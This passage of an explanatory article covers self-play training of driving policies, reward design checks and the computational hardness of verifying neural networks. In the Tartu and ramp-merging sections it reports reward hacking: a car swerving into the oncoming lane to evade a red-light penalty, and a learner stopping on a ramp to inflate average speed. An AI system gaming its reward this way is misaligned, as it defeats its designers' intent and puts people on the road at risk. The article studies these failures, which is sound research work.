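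It beat the best earlier systems on all three benchmarks. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the previous best. In Waymax it collided in 0.43% of 44,097 scenes, compared with 4.59% for a policy trained by imitation. The researchers reviewed all 187 of Gigaflow's Waymax collisions and blamed their driver for five. They attributed the rest to unavoidable behaviour by the benchmark's own cars, such as swerving into their driver's car, or to scenes that began with a collision already in progress, typically with a pedestrian. This was their assessment of their own system, but they published videos of the collisions.

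A high score also depends on what a benchmark counts. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalise it. In a *DriveZero* experiment, adding a red-light penalty to a driving policy's training cut its red-light violations from 3.88% to 2.03%. Its scores nevertheless fell in all six nuPlan evaluations, so a team choosing software by those scores would have kept the version that ran more red lights.

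### What 17.5 years between incidents means

In another test, Gigaflow's drivers averaged 3 million km between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). That is 17.5 years of continuous driving at about 20 km/h. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States.

The two figures come from very different traffic. In the Gigaflow test, the same network drove all 50 cars in each world, with every car's weights set for caution. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, used regular traffic-light cycles and made each vehicle appear 10 cm larger on every side. The network made 15 decisions a second, compared with about three in training. The American figure covers driving on ice and by people who were drunk or looking at their phones.

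*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives reason to doubt that safety among copies carries over to other traffic. Its researchers trained planners by self-play for 100 billion steps and counted their at-fault collisions, both in traffic made up of copies and among cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead. More training did not close the gap between the two. They recommend Gigaflow's randomised reward weights as a remedy because they make a policy train among drivers unlike itself. Gigaflow's results on the outside benchmarks are therefore better evidence of its ability than the 17.5-year figure, which came from traffic made up of copies.

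### The University of Tartu's attempt

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, followed Gigaflow's approach with much less computing power. They eventually want to run a real car in Tartu, Estonia, so they trained on a detailed map of the city. The table compares Gigaflow with their main network.

| | Gigaflow | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving during training | 9,500 years | 57 years |
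| Adjustable numbers in the network | about 6 million | about 640,000 |
| Training roads | 136 km, synthetic | 436 km of lanes, real city |
| Score on CARLA's standard test routes | 93 | 29 |
| Average share of a CARLA route completed | 97% | 84% |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 2.20% |

Experience alone does not explain the gap. A second Tartu network with a simpler design practised for 630 simulated years and scored 30 on the same CARLA routes. The main network completed most of its routes but lost many points for breaking traffic rules, especially at red lights.

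Sisask and colleagues watched 110 red-light violations by a car that had trained in their simulator and was tested in another, CARLA. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. Their simulator penalised a car only for touching the stop line while the light was red, whereas CARLA also penalises a car that has passed the line but has not fully entered the junction.

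The other 16% or so were reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the Tartu simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and the line does not extend across the oncoming lane. The car swerved into the oncoming lane, went around the line and drove through the junction without losing any reward for running the red light. It is easy to see afterwards that the designers wanted the car to stay out of the junction on red but had written a penalty only for touching the line.

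They suggest closing this loophole with an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. They cannot explain why Gigaflow's drivers very rarely ran red lights, although as far as they know its lights and penalties worked in much the same way. Nobody could have predicted from reading the two reward functions which drivers would run red lights.

The car also ignored some rules without any cheating, because no reward depended on them. In 63 test scenarios, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line, where it should give way. They would have collided if neither had changed speed. No collisions occurred, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road let the other go first. When the researchers reran the scenarios with the stop lines hidden from the network, yielding behaviour changed in only one of the 63, so they found no evidence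 that the network used the lines.

The cars had apparently worked out their own way of deciding who goes first, which is safe as long as both cars follow it. But a human on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait, and a car that practises only with copies of itself would never encounter that misunderstanding. Results at stop signs in CARLA hint at the danger. The researchers reviewed 117 cases in which the car failed to stop properly and found that 14% created a dangerous situation. In most of the others, there was nobody the car needed to give way to.

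When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped before the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%. Sisask and colleagues point out that they gave no reward for yielding to pedestrians. The network also receives no label that distinguishes pedestrians from vehicles, although it could infer the difference from size and speed.

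Passing behind a pedestrian makes sense under these rewards because it avoids a collision and loses little time. It also relies on the simulator's pedestrians following fixed paths and never reacting to cars. A real person who sees a car coming may stop or step back.

Sisask and colleagues propose using larger networks, training for longer, and adding rewards or human examples for the rules the cars did not learn. Some of these rewards will be hard to write. For example, they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line, though most driving examiners can judge this at a glance.

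### The car that parks on the ramp

The Tartu loophole came from a badly drawn line, but a reward can also fail when every measurement is accurate. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a motorway where cars join from a ramp. They rewarded the learner for high average speed, which sounds almost the same as their goal of short journeys for everyone.

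Suppose ten cars are on the motorway and the learner controls an eleventh on the ramp. If it merges, the others must make room and all eleven travel at 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the ten continue at 30 and the average speed of all eleven is (10 × 30 + 0)/11, or about 27.3. A learner rewarded for average speed therefore stops on the ramp.

Suppose that every car has 3 km left to travel. If the learner merges, all 11 cars take 120 seconds each, or 1,320 seconds in total. If the learner parks, the other ten take 100 seconds each, or 1,000 in total. Parking is therefore worse for total journey time if the learner takes more than 320 seconds to arrive or stays parked and never arrives.

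The same reward would have passed a test in lighter traffic. With four cars on the motorway and the same speeds, parking gives an average speed of 24 and merging gives 25, so the learner merges. With five cars the two choices tie, and with six or more it parks.

In Pan and colleagues' experiment, driving behaviour changed suddenly as the networks got larger. Cars controlled by smaller networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly. Those controlled by larger networks learned to stop instead, which raised the average speed but left their passengers stuck. Three of the four flawed traffic rewards in the study produced a sudden change like this. A company that tested a reward on a small network could therefore see sensible driving, then get different behaviour from the full-sized network.

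Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the ramp example to define reward hacking more exactly. They start from a base policy, such as human driving. A reward is a reasonable stand-in for the true goal if the two are correlated in situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the stand-in does worse on the true goal than the base policy. Average speed qualifies as a stand-in because faster flow means shorter journeys in ordinary traffic. But people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic doesn't show whether the correlation holds when a car does.

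The policy trained with average speed as its reward did about 25 times worse on Laidlaw and colleagues' measure of total commute time than a standard model of human driving did.

### Testing a reward function before training

Researchers can catch some bad reward functions with arithmetic before any car learns from them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to published research. One check compares the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward function should give it the higher total.

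A reward function fails this check if a car earns more by driving and crashing than by staying parked. For example, if the function gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 3 points for a crash, a car that crashes halfway through a 10-km trip earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, while a parked car earns 0. Knox and colleagues could run the check on nine published reward functions, and seven failed.

A second check is to calculate how much risk a reward function allows. If the crash penalty is raised to 50 points, a crashed trip totals −45 and the function passes the first check. Over 100 km, however, nine successful trips earn 90 points and two crashed trips lose 90, so the car scores zero, the same as a car that never drives. The designer has in effect approved one crash every 50 km.

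Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. One of the nine came from a racing game, where this hardly matters, but the others were for road driving.

Gigaflow's rewards would also do badly on this check. In its cautious setting, a crash at 10 metres per second loses 4 points and each goal reached earns 1, so a driver that crashes once and reaches five goals still gains reward overall, ignoring the small terms. Yet its drivers went 3 million km between incidents. The check measures how often a driver could crash and still gain reward, but a skilled driver can usually reach its goals without crashing. The trade-off between crashes and goals matters when it can't, for example when the only way to make progress through heavy traffic is to force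 a gap.

Knox and colleagues also warn against rewarding behaviour that usually accompanies good driving instead of good driving itself. At least 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed did this. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving oddly. Gigaflow's bonus for staying in the middle of the lane is a small reward of this type. Another check is for outcomes that the reward function omits. The Tartu pedestrians illustrate the problem, since a reward function with no term for giving way doesn't reward a car for doing it.

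How researchers design their rewards is also a worry. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the weights by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. This removes the faults that the team notices, but the finished reward may produce different driving on other roads or after longer training, as happened when Pan and colleagues enlarged their networks.

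One argument for lenient crash penalties is that an untrained car crashes constantly, so a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

### Why rare accidents make learning noisy

The right penalty for a crash may be enormous. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre, the penalty would have to be 829,000 points to require 829,000 km between crashes. A 2016 paper co-written by Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, had already explained why penalties this large cause trouble (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*).

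The argument concerns a manoeuvre such as overtaking. Ordinary attempts score between −1 and 1, and an accident, which has probability p, scores −r. Accidents therefore lower the average score by about p × r. For this reduction to outweigh the ordinary differences between a brisk overtake and a timid one, r must be much larger than 1/p. But the variance of the score, which measures how widely scores scatter between attempts, grows with p × r², so it must also be much larger than 1/p.

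Suppose one overtake in a million ends in an accident and the penalty is 10 million points. Accidents then lower the average score by 10 points per overtake, which is enough to matter. The variance they add is about 10⁻⁶ × (10⁷)², or 100 million, so the standard deviation is about 10,000 points. Estimating the average score to within about one point would therefore require simulating about 100 million overtakes.

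If an accident happens about once in a million overtakes and the learning algorithm updates the network after every 10,000, about 99 updates in 100 include no accident, and overtaking looks safe. The other update includes an accident that lowers the average reward by 1,000 points, which outweighs anything else the network could have learned from that batch. A smaller penalty makes learning smoother, but the reward function then tolerates crashes again.

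Gigaflow appears to avoid part of the problem. Its penalties are small and its drivers crash often early in training, so they have many accidents to learn from. It also has a second network, the critic, which predicts how much reward an agent will collect from its current situation. The predicted reward falls when a car takes a corner too fast or is directly in front of a much faster vehicle. Actions that lead to such situations get low scores even if no crash follows, so the policy can also learn from near misses.

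However, the critic learns from the same simulated experience as the policy. Like KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, it may give no warning in situations that training hardly covered.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew a different conclusion. They used learning for what they called "desires", such as when to overtake, and left safety to hand-written constraints on the car's path. The learner then doesn't need a huge penalty for crashing. But the constraints have to be right, and reinforcement learning does not check them.

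### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Even with more careful rewards and hard constraints, cars can develop their own conventions, as the Tartu cars did. The main remedy is to train cars with one another while penalising them for behaving unlike people.

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, first trained a reference model on recordings of human traffic. At every moment, it gives a probability to each movement a driver might make. They then trained much smaller networks by self-play, using the usual rewards and a penalty for differing from the reference model's probabilities. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a) × log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over all possible movements a, where π is the smaller network's probability and π_ref is the reference model's.

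As a simplified example, suppose human drivers approaching an occupied crossing brake 90% of the time and hold their speed 10% of the time. A learner with the same habits receives no penalty. One that reverses the two percentages has a divergence of 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76. Each time it meets the situation, its reward is reduced by that amount multiplied by a weight the designers choose, so they don't have to write a rule about crossings.

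The anchor made the simulated traffic more lifelike. On Waymo's realism score, which compares simulated traffic with recordings, plain self-play got 0.710, the anchored version 0.741 and the best model trained by imitation 0.766. These differences are bigger than they look, because even traffic in which nobody moves gets 0.50 on the 2023 version of the score, as Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report. The best of the anchored simulations stayed about 4 metres from the recorded paths on average, compared with nearly 13 for plain self-play. The anchored models had fewer collisions and left the road less often than the imitation models, and they ran about ten times faster.

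Anchoring also works on the ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues again trained a policy on average speed, but added a penalty for straying from the base policy, and commute times fell to about half those of the human-driving model. They prefer to penalise unusual situations rather than unusual actions. Their training objective is the reward minus λ√χ², where λ sets the strength of the penalty and χ² measures how far the learner's driving differs from the base policy's. To calculate χ², they divide how often each combination of situation and action occurs in the learner's driving by how often it occurs in the base policy's, average this ratio over the learner's driving, and subtract one.

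If waiting on the ramp makes up 0.01% of human driving and 10% of the learner's, the ratio is 1,000 and this habit alone adds about 100 to χ². The weight λ is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r now stands for the correlation between the reward and the true goal in human driving, not an accident penalty. λ can therefore be smaller when the reward tracks the goal more closely. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the gain in reward exceeds the penalty for departing from human driving, the true goal has improved too. But to know r, somebody must score human driving by the true goal, which the designers found hard to write down.

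Laidlaw and colleagues also show mathematically that penalties on actions alone, the kind that Chang and colleagues use, cannot in general guarantee an improvement in the true goal. A car may choose slightly unusual actions and, after many of them, reach a situation that people almost never get into. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, such penalties worked nearly as well as the alternative, so the difference may be modest in practice.

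Anchoring also has more obvious drawbacks. Self-play was attractive because it needed no human recordings, but anchoring requires someone to collect them and to train and maintain a reference model. Each of Chang and colleagues' training runs took 24 to 48 hours, and memory limited how far they could scale up. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that such penalties tie a learner to recorded driving when it might have found something better. People speed, follow too closely and roll through stop signs, and an accurate model of human driving gives these habits high probabilities. The anchor is also least reliable in emergencies, because recordings contain few of them.

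Chang and colleagues found that the realism score can be misleading. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated driver went straight on, which was legal but lowered its score. Where faulty sensor data made a recorded car appear to collide, simulated cars scored higher if they collided too.

Papers from 2026 take different approaches to human data. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding it for behaviour that is hard to reward, and cite a paper by Cornelisse and colleagues that, according to its title, uses "self-play and a pinch of human data". *TerraZero* and *SHRED* (2026) continue without human demonstrations. *SHRED* gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving, in the hope that greater variety will partly make up for the lack of human data.

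### What the simulators leave out

A learner can exploit errors in simulated physics as readily as errors in a reward function. Early Tartu policies took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, until the researchers limited the grip of the tyres. The researchers also had to randomly vary each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another simulator. Moving to a real car would add further differences, such as worn tyres, wet roads and delays between a command and its effect.

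Simulated people are even cruder. *SHRED* points out that every road user in Gigaflow moves according to the same equations, which describe a steered vehicle. A Gigaflow pedestrian therefore moves like a very small car and cannot step sideways off a kerb, so the simulation cannot show how a driver would respond to a child who does.

Most of these drivers also receive accurate lists of what is around them. Gigaflow adds some noise and limits how many road users an agent can see, but it does not model one vehicle hiding another. Sisask and colleagues list hidden objects and detection errors among the obstacles to using their policy on real streets. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) brings sensing into the training by using camera images instead, though these still come from a simulator. Learning from images by reinforcement would take too much experience, so it combines self-play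 with DAgger, the form of imitation learning that uses expert corrections.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that all their work took place in simulation, and that nobody can claim these policies work in the physical world until someone has transferred them to it. Even the simulated crash rate is hard to interpret, as their account of removing bugs shows. Once crashes had become extremely rare, mistakes in the simulator would have caused most of the remaining ones, so the team watched videos of crashes to trace the errors. Many cars that had supposedly left the road had crossed gaps in the map, some less than a millimetre wide. The videos exposed errors that produced false crashes, but they would not have exposed an error that let a car pass safely through a situation that would kill someone on a real road.

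## Why checking a neural network is mathematically hard

Crash videos and trained adversaries can reveal faults in a policy, but they cannot show that none remain. A proof could rule out any fault that someone can define exactly. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines the task as determining whether a network f maps any input x in a set X to an output in a set Y of unsafe outputs. Such an x is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network is safe on all of X, which usually contains infinitely many inputs.

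In the zebra crossing example, a policy whose inputs are the car's speed v and its distance d from a person on the crossing must command a deceleration of at least v²/2d. Standard tools accept only linear inequalities as descriptions of X and Y, so engineers would divide the range of speeds and distances into small boxes. In the box from 9 to 10 metres per second and from 28 to 30 metres, the hardest stop needs 10²/(2 × 28), or about 1.79 metres per second squared. If Y is every command below 1.8 and no input in the box leads to Y, the policy brakes hard enough throughout that box.

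### Two cases for every undecided unit

Most of the mathematical results concern networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number z. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs 0. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

If we knew which units were active, the network would reduce to a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard and fast method for systems of linear inequalities, could then answer the question. But a unit may be active for some inputs in X and inactive for others, and each of these undecided units doubles the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) points out that n units can split the problem into 2ⁿ smaller ones. With 100 undecided units, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, cases. A computer that checked a billion cases a second would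 need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

Units that stay active or inactive throughout X add no cases. For example, a unit whose z always lies between 2 and 5 passes z on unchanged. A smaller X usually leaves fewer units undecided, which is one reason to use small boxes.

### A network with two units

Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

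For positive x, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0. For negative x, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs −x. The network's output is therefore the distance of x from zero, which never exceeds 1 because x lies between −1 and 1. This is below the safe limit of 1.5, so the network is safe, but a verifier has to prove this without using a graph.

The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which pushes a range of values through the network layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The calculation includes the case where both units output 1, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

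An over-approximation is a range that contains every possible output and some impossible ones. If the range stays within the limit, the network is certainly safe. If it crosses the limit, the network may be unsafe, or the result may be a false alarm, as it is here.

Splitting the inputs at x = 0 removes this false alarm. The second unit is always inactive when x is between 0 and 1, so the bound on y is 1 + 0 = 1. The first unit is always inactive when x is between −1 and 0, so the bound is again 1. Both bounds are below 1.5, which proves the network safe. Branch-and-bound applies this procedure to larger networks. It repeatedly computes bounds and splits any region not yet proved safe, until none remain or it finds a counterexample. It can split a region by dividing an input's range or by treating a unit's active and inactive cases separately.

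A better bound can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, so y cannot exceed 1. This method, called linear relaxation, works better than plain ranges because it accounts for both units having the same x.

Bounding each ReLU with straight lines doesn't always give a tight enough limit. Suppose a network has three inputs, each between 0 and 1, and adds up the distances between them: |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|. Each distance takes two ReLUs. Using only the range of each ReLU gives an upper bound of 6 on the output, and using straight lines gives 3. The true maximum is 2, because when one input is 0 and another is 1, they are 1 apart, and the third input's distances to them add up to 1 wherever it is. To certify that the output never exceeds 2.5, a verifier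 that uses these bounds has to split the problem into cases.

Verifiers therefore come in two kinds, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. Incomplete verifiers stop after computing bounds, so they are fast but sometimes reach no verdict. Complete verifiers continue until they have an answer, but in the worst case the time they need grows exponentially. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, is complete. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes how Reluplex keeps a trial value for every unit, repairs the values that break a rule, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs don't settle it.

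### How hard the question is

The network with three inputs also shows why nobody has found a method that is always fast. We can draw the network as a set of dots, one for each input, with a line between each pair whose distance the network adds up. Soltanalian (2026) notes in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that this construction works for any drawing of dots and lines. If we hold all inputs but one fixed, we can always move the remaining one to 0 or 1 without lowering the output. The output therefore reaches its maximum in at least one case where every input is 0 or 1. These values sort the dots into two groups, and the output is the number of lines between the groups.

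Finding the sorting with the most such lines is a problem called MaxCut. With 100 dots there are 2⁹⁹ ways to sort them, and nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time on every drawing. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would give us such a method, because we could use it to check whether the output can reach 50, then 51, and so on.

MaxCut belongs to a large family of problems that are equally hard in this sense. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer, given a short piece of evidence. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-complete problems, although nobody has proved it.

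Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the verification question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The proof translates a logical formula into a network, with one input for each true-or-false variable, so it has to force every input to be exactly 0 or 1. The original component for this also allowed values in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only when x is 0 or 1. This is the two-unit network from above, shifted sideways and down.

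The claim that a network is unsafe can be checked quickly if it comes with a list of which units are active, because linear programming can test that list. No comparably short evidence is known for the claim that a network is safe, so a proof of safety may be far longer than a counterexample.

Two papers address whether simpler networks are easier to check. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) covers networks with few inputs or few layers, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) covers networks with very few units in each layer. The table shows which of these restrictions make checking easier.

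| Restriction on the ReLU network | Still NP-hard? | Shown by |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer and one output | Yes | Sälzer and Lange |
| Weights limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value | Yes | Sälzer and Lange |
| At most four units in any layer | Yes | Bournez and colleagues |
| One input, any number of layers | Yes | Froese and colleagues |
| Fixed number of inputs and of layers | No, but the time rises steeply with both | Froese and colleagues |
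| Fixed number of ReLUs | No | Sälzer and Lange |

"NP-hard" means at least as hard as every problem in NP. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), limiting a network's width alone doesn't help verification tools, although it had been natural to hope it would.

Limiting the number of inputs helps only when there are very few. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each, so a verifier can check them one by one. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has on the order of 100² = 10,000 pieces if it has two inputs, and up to about 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ if it has ten. Froese and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption about logical formulas, no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case than checking every piece. A policy that takes in only speed and distance is therefore relatively easy to check, but one that takes in a camera image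 has hundreds of thousands of inputs or more.

Even a rough answer is hard to compute. Froese and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to estimate a network's largest output to within any constant factor, even a thousand. The problem also remains hard when smooth functions replace ReLUs. For these networks, Bournez and colleagues prove that a version of the question with a small tolerance around the unsafe set is NP-complete, even with only six units per layer.

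### Counting the unsafe inputs

A single counterexample doesn't show whether a network fails almost everywhere or only in one small, unusual region. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines the violation rate as the fraction of inputs in the set X that are unsafe. The paper rounds inputs to a fixed number of decimal places so that they can be counted. In its small example, the network takes two values between 0 and 1, each rounded to two decimal places. Of the 10,201 possible inputs, 8,951 are unsafe, a rate of 87.7%.

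Exact counting is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. It is at least as hard as the yes-or-no question, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero. The same researchers offer a randomised method that bounds the rate with a stated level of confidence and needs much less computation.

Even an exact violation rate gives only the share of possible inputs that are unsafe. Turning it into a crash risk requires knowing how often each input occurs on the road. For example, if we lower the safe limit in the two-unit network to 0.9, every x above 0.9 or below −0.9 becomes unsafe, which is 10% of the range. The network will almost never fail if x stays near zero in ordinary driving, but it will fail most of the time if x is usually near 1.

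### What the closed loop adds

These results concern a single decision. Verifying the closed loop, where each decision affects the next input, means determining whether any drive that begins in a given set of situations can reach an unsafe one, such as a collision. Besides the network, engineers need a model of how the car and everyone around it will respond.

Even if each decision is safe on its own, the whole drive may not be. A steering policy that never lets the car drift more than 5 centimetres between decisions passes any one-step check with that limit. But if the drift is always to the left, the car can be 2 metres off course after 40 decisions.

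The usual method computes a reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in after one step, then uses that set as the starting point for the next step. Each set is an over-approximation, so the excess can accumulate. Suppose the car starts at a distance x from the middle of its lane, at most 1 metre to either side, and the policy steers it back by ½ReLU(x) − ½ReLU(−x), which equals half of x. The true distance halves at every step, so after ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the middle.

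With plain ranges, the distance lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so the new distance, x minus the correction, appears to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. This calculation includes cars that are already too far left and steer further left, which this policy never does. The range grows by half at every step and reaches about 58 metres on either side after ten steps. Linear relaxation avoids the problem in this example. On realistic systems, Marzari and colleagues' survey finds that the excess still grows with the number of steps, and that the splitting needed to control it limits the size of the problems these methods can handle.

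Bournez and colleagues studied how hard it is to verify the closed loop in its simplest form, a ReLU network with at most four units per layer whose output becomes its next input. Deciding whether the network can reach an unsafe state within T steps is NP-complete if the size of the problem grows in proportion to T. If T is written as an ordinary number, so that seven digits can specify a million steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, and mathematicians have proved that no fast method exists for such problems. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network.

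The proof uses the network as a computer. The digits of numbers between 0 and 1 store the memory, and repeated passes through the network carry out the steps of a program. Whether the network ever reaches a certain state is then the same question as whether a program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

The undecidable case does not arise for a real car, because its computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits and its trips end. Verification still takes a great deal of computation. At ten decisions a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 steps. A verifier could treat the drive as a single network 36,000 times as deep, but if each decision involves 100 undecided units, that network would have 3.6 million of them.

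### Memory and attention

A driver who sees a cyclist pass behind a van expects the cyclist to reappear. A policy needs some form of memory to take the unseen cyclist into account. A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each decision to the next, so the same camera image can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

To verify such a policy, engineers must consider every hidden state that some real sequence of events could produce. Marzari and colleagues explain that nobody has a good way to tell these states from ones that could never arise. An over-approximation includes both, so a verifier may report a collision that depends on an impossible hidden state. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network of a common type, whether some sequence of inputs pushes its output above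 one half.

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, instead take in a whole sequence of observations and calculate how much weight to give each one, a step called attention. Attention multiplies together quantities that each depend on the input, so the network is not linear even if we know which ReLUs are active. The methods described above therefore need further approximations.

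In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) ask whether any input makes a transformer give a particular output. The question is undecidable for idealised transformers with exact arithmetic and inputs of any length. It becomes decidable if either the input length or the number of digits is limited, but it can still be NEXP-hard. A car's computer has both limits, so a verifier could in principle answer the question, though perhaps not in a useful amount of time.

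### When there is no property to prove

Even a verifier that answered all of these questions instantly could not prove that a car driven from camera images brakes for pedestrians, because nobody can define X, the set of images with a pedestrian in the way. Bollig makes the same point about a network that recognises animals. Defining when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and if we could do it, we probably wouldn't need the network.

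Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that a formal specification needs a labelling function, which lists the statements that are true in each state. Engineers can write "whenever a pedestrian is in the way, the car brakes at the next step" in temporal logic, a precise language for statements about time, but the formula relies on the labelling function to determine when a pedestrian is in the way. That function is easy to write for a simulator like Gigaflow, which stores everyone's position, but nobody can write it for a grid of pixels.

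Engineers could train a second network to do the labelling. A proof would then show that the car brakes whenever the second network reports a pedestrian, but it would not cover pedestrians that network misses. Engineers could also use a million labelled photographs as X, but checking a finite list of photographs is only testing.

Researchers often prove robustness instead, meaning that small changes to the pixels of a given image do not change the network's output. This requires no definition of a pedestrian, but a network that outputs "road clear" for every image is perfectly robust. The allowed changes are also much smaller than ordinary differences between scenes. If a person in a black coat stands against a white wall and the camera turns very slightly, pixels along the coat's edge switch from white to black, a far larger change than the proof allows.

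Bollig lists another property that avoids the problem, equivalence, which means that two networks give the same answer for every input in a set. Proving equivalence could help a company that shrinks a large network to fit in a car, because whatever it knew about the original's answers on those inputs would also be true of the smaller network. This doesn't help when the two networks take different inputs, as General Motors' teacher and student do.

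Engineers can also limit verification to the part of the system that receives a list of objects, where "a pedestrian within 30 metres" is a simple inequality. The proof then holds only if the list is correct, and an end-to-end network may not produce a list at all.

The specification problem is largely separate from the computational one. It would remain even if computers were infinitely fast, and a perfect definition of a pedestrian would not shorten the calculation.

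### Whether the worst case matters

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and a car's network isn't designed to be hard to verify. As Katz and colleagues point out, programs that solve logical formulas routinely handle large industrial problems, although that task is also NP-complete. In their experiments, Reluplex could skip many of the ReLUs, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more.

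*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives a more general reason for optimism. An activation pattern is one combination of active and inactive units, and only the patterns that actually occur matter. For networks with random starting weights, the paper proves that the average number of these patterns is at most about the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs, regardless of depth. Its experiments suggest that this also holds during training. A network with 1,000 units and two inputs would then have at most about a million patterns on average, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

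The bound is useful for a policy that takes in speed and distance, but a camera image has so many inputs that the bound rules out practically nothing.

Another hope is that the hard cases require exactly aligned weights, like those in the logical constructions, and that the messier weights of a real network would make them easier. Soltanalian tested this mathematically by adding random noise to every weight. The construction turns a logical formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the network's largest output is m/3. For the other formulas in the proof, every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied, so the output never exceeds 0.3m.

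The gap between the two cases grows with the number of clauses, m, and so does the combined effect of the noise. But if the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of about 0.0005, for weights between −1 and 1, the probability that the noise closes the gap and changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for 64 clauses. An exact verifier that was fast on average over such noise, for every original network, would therefore give a fast randomised method for solving every problem in NP. Most researchers think no such method exists.

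Soltanalian notes that this theorem starts from networks built to be hard to verify, and does not show that networks trained for ordinary tasks are hard to verify. It rules out only the argument that messy weights alone make verification easy. How hard it is to verify the network in a particular car remains an empirical question, but size is a serious obstacle. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge for existing tools.

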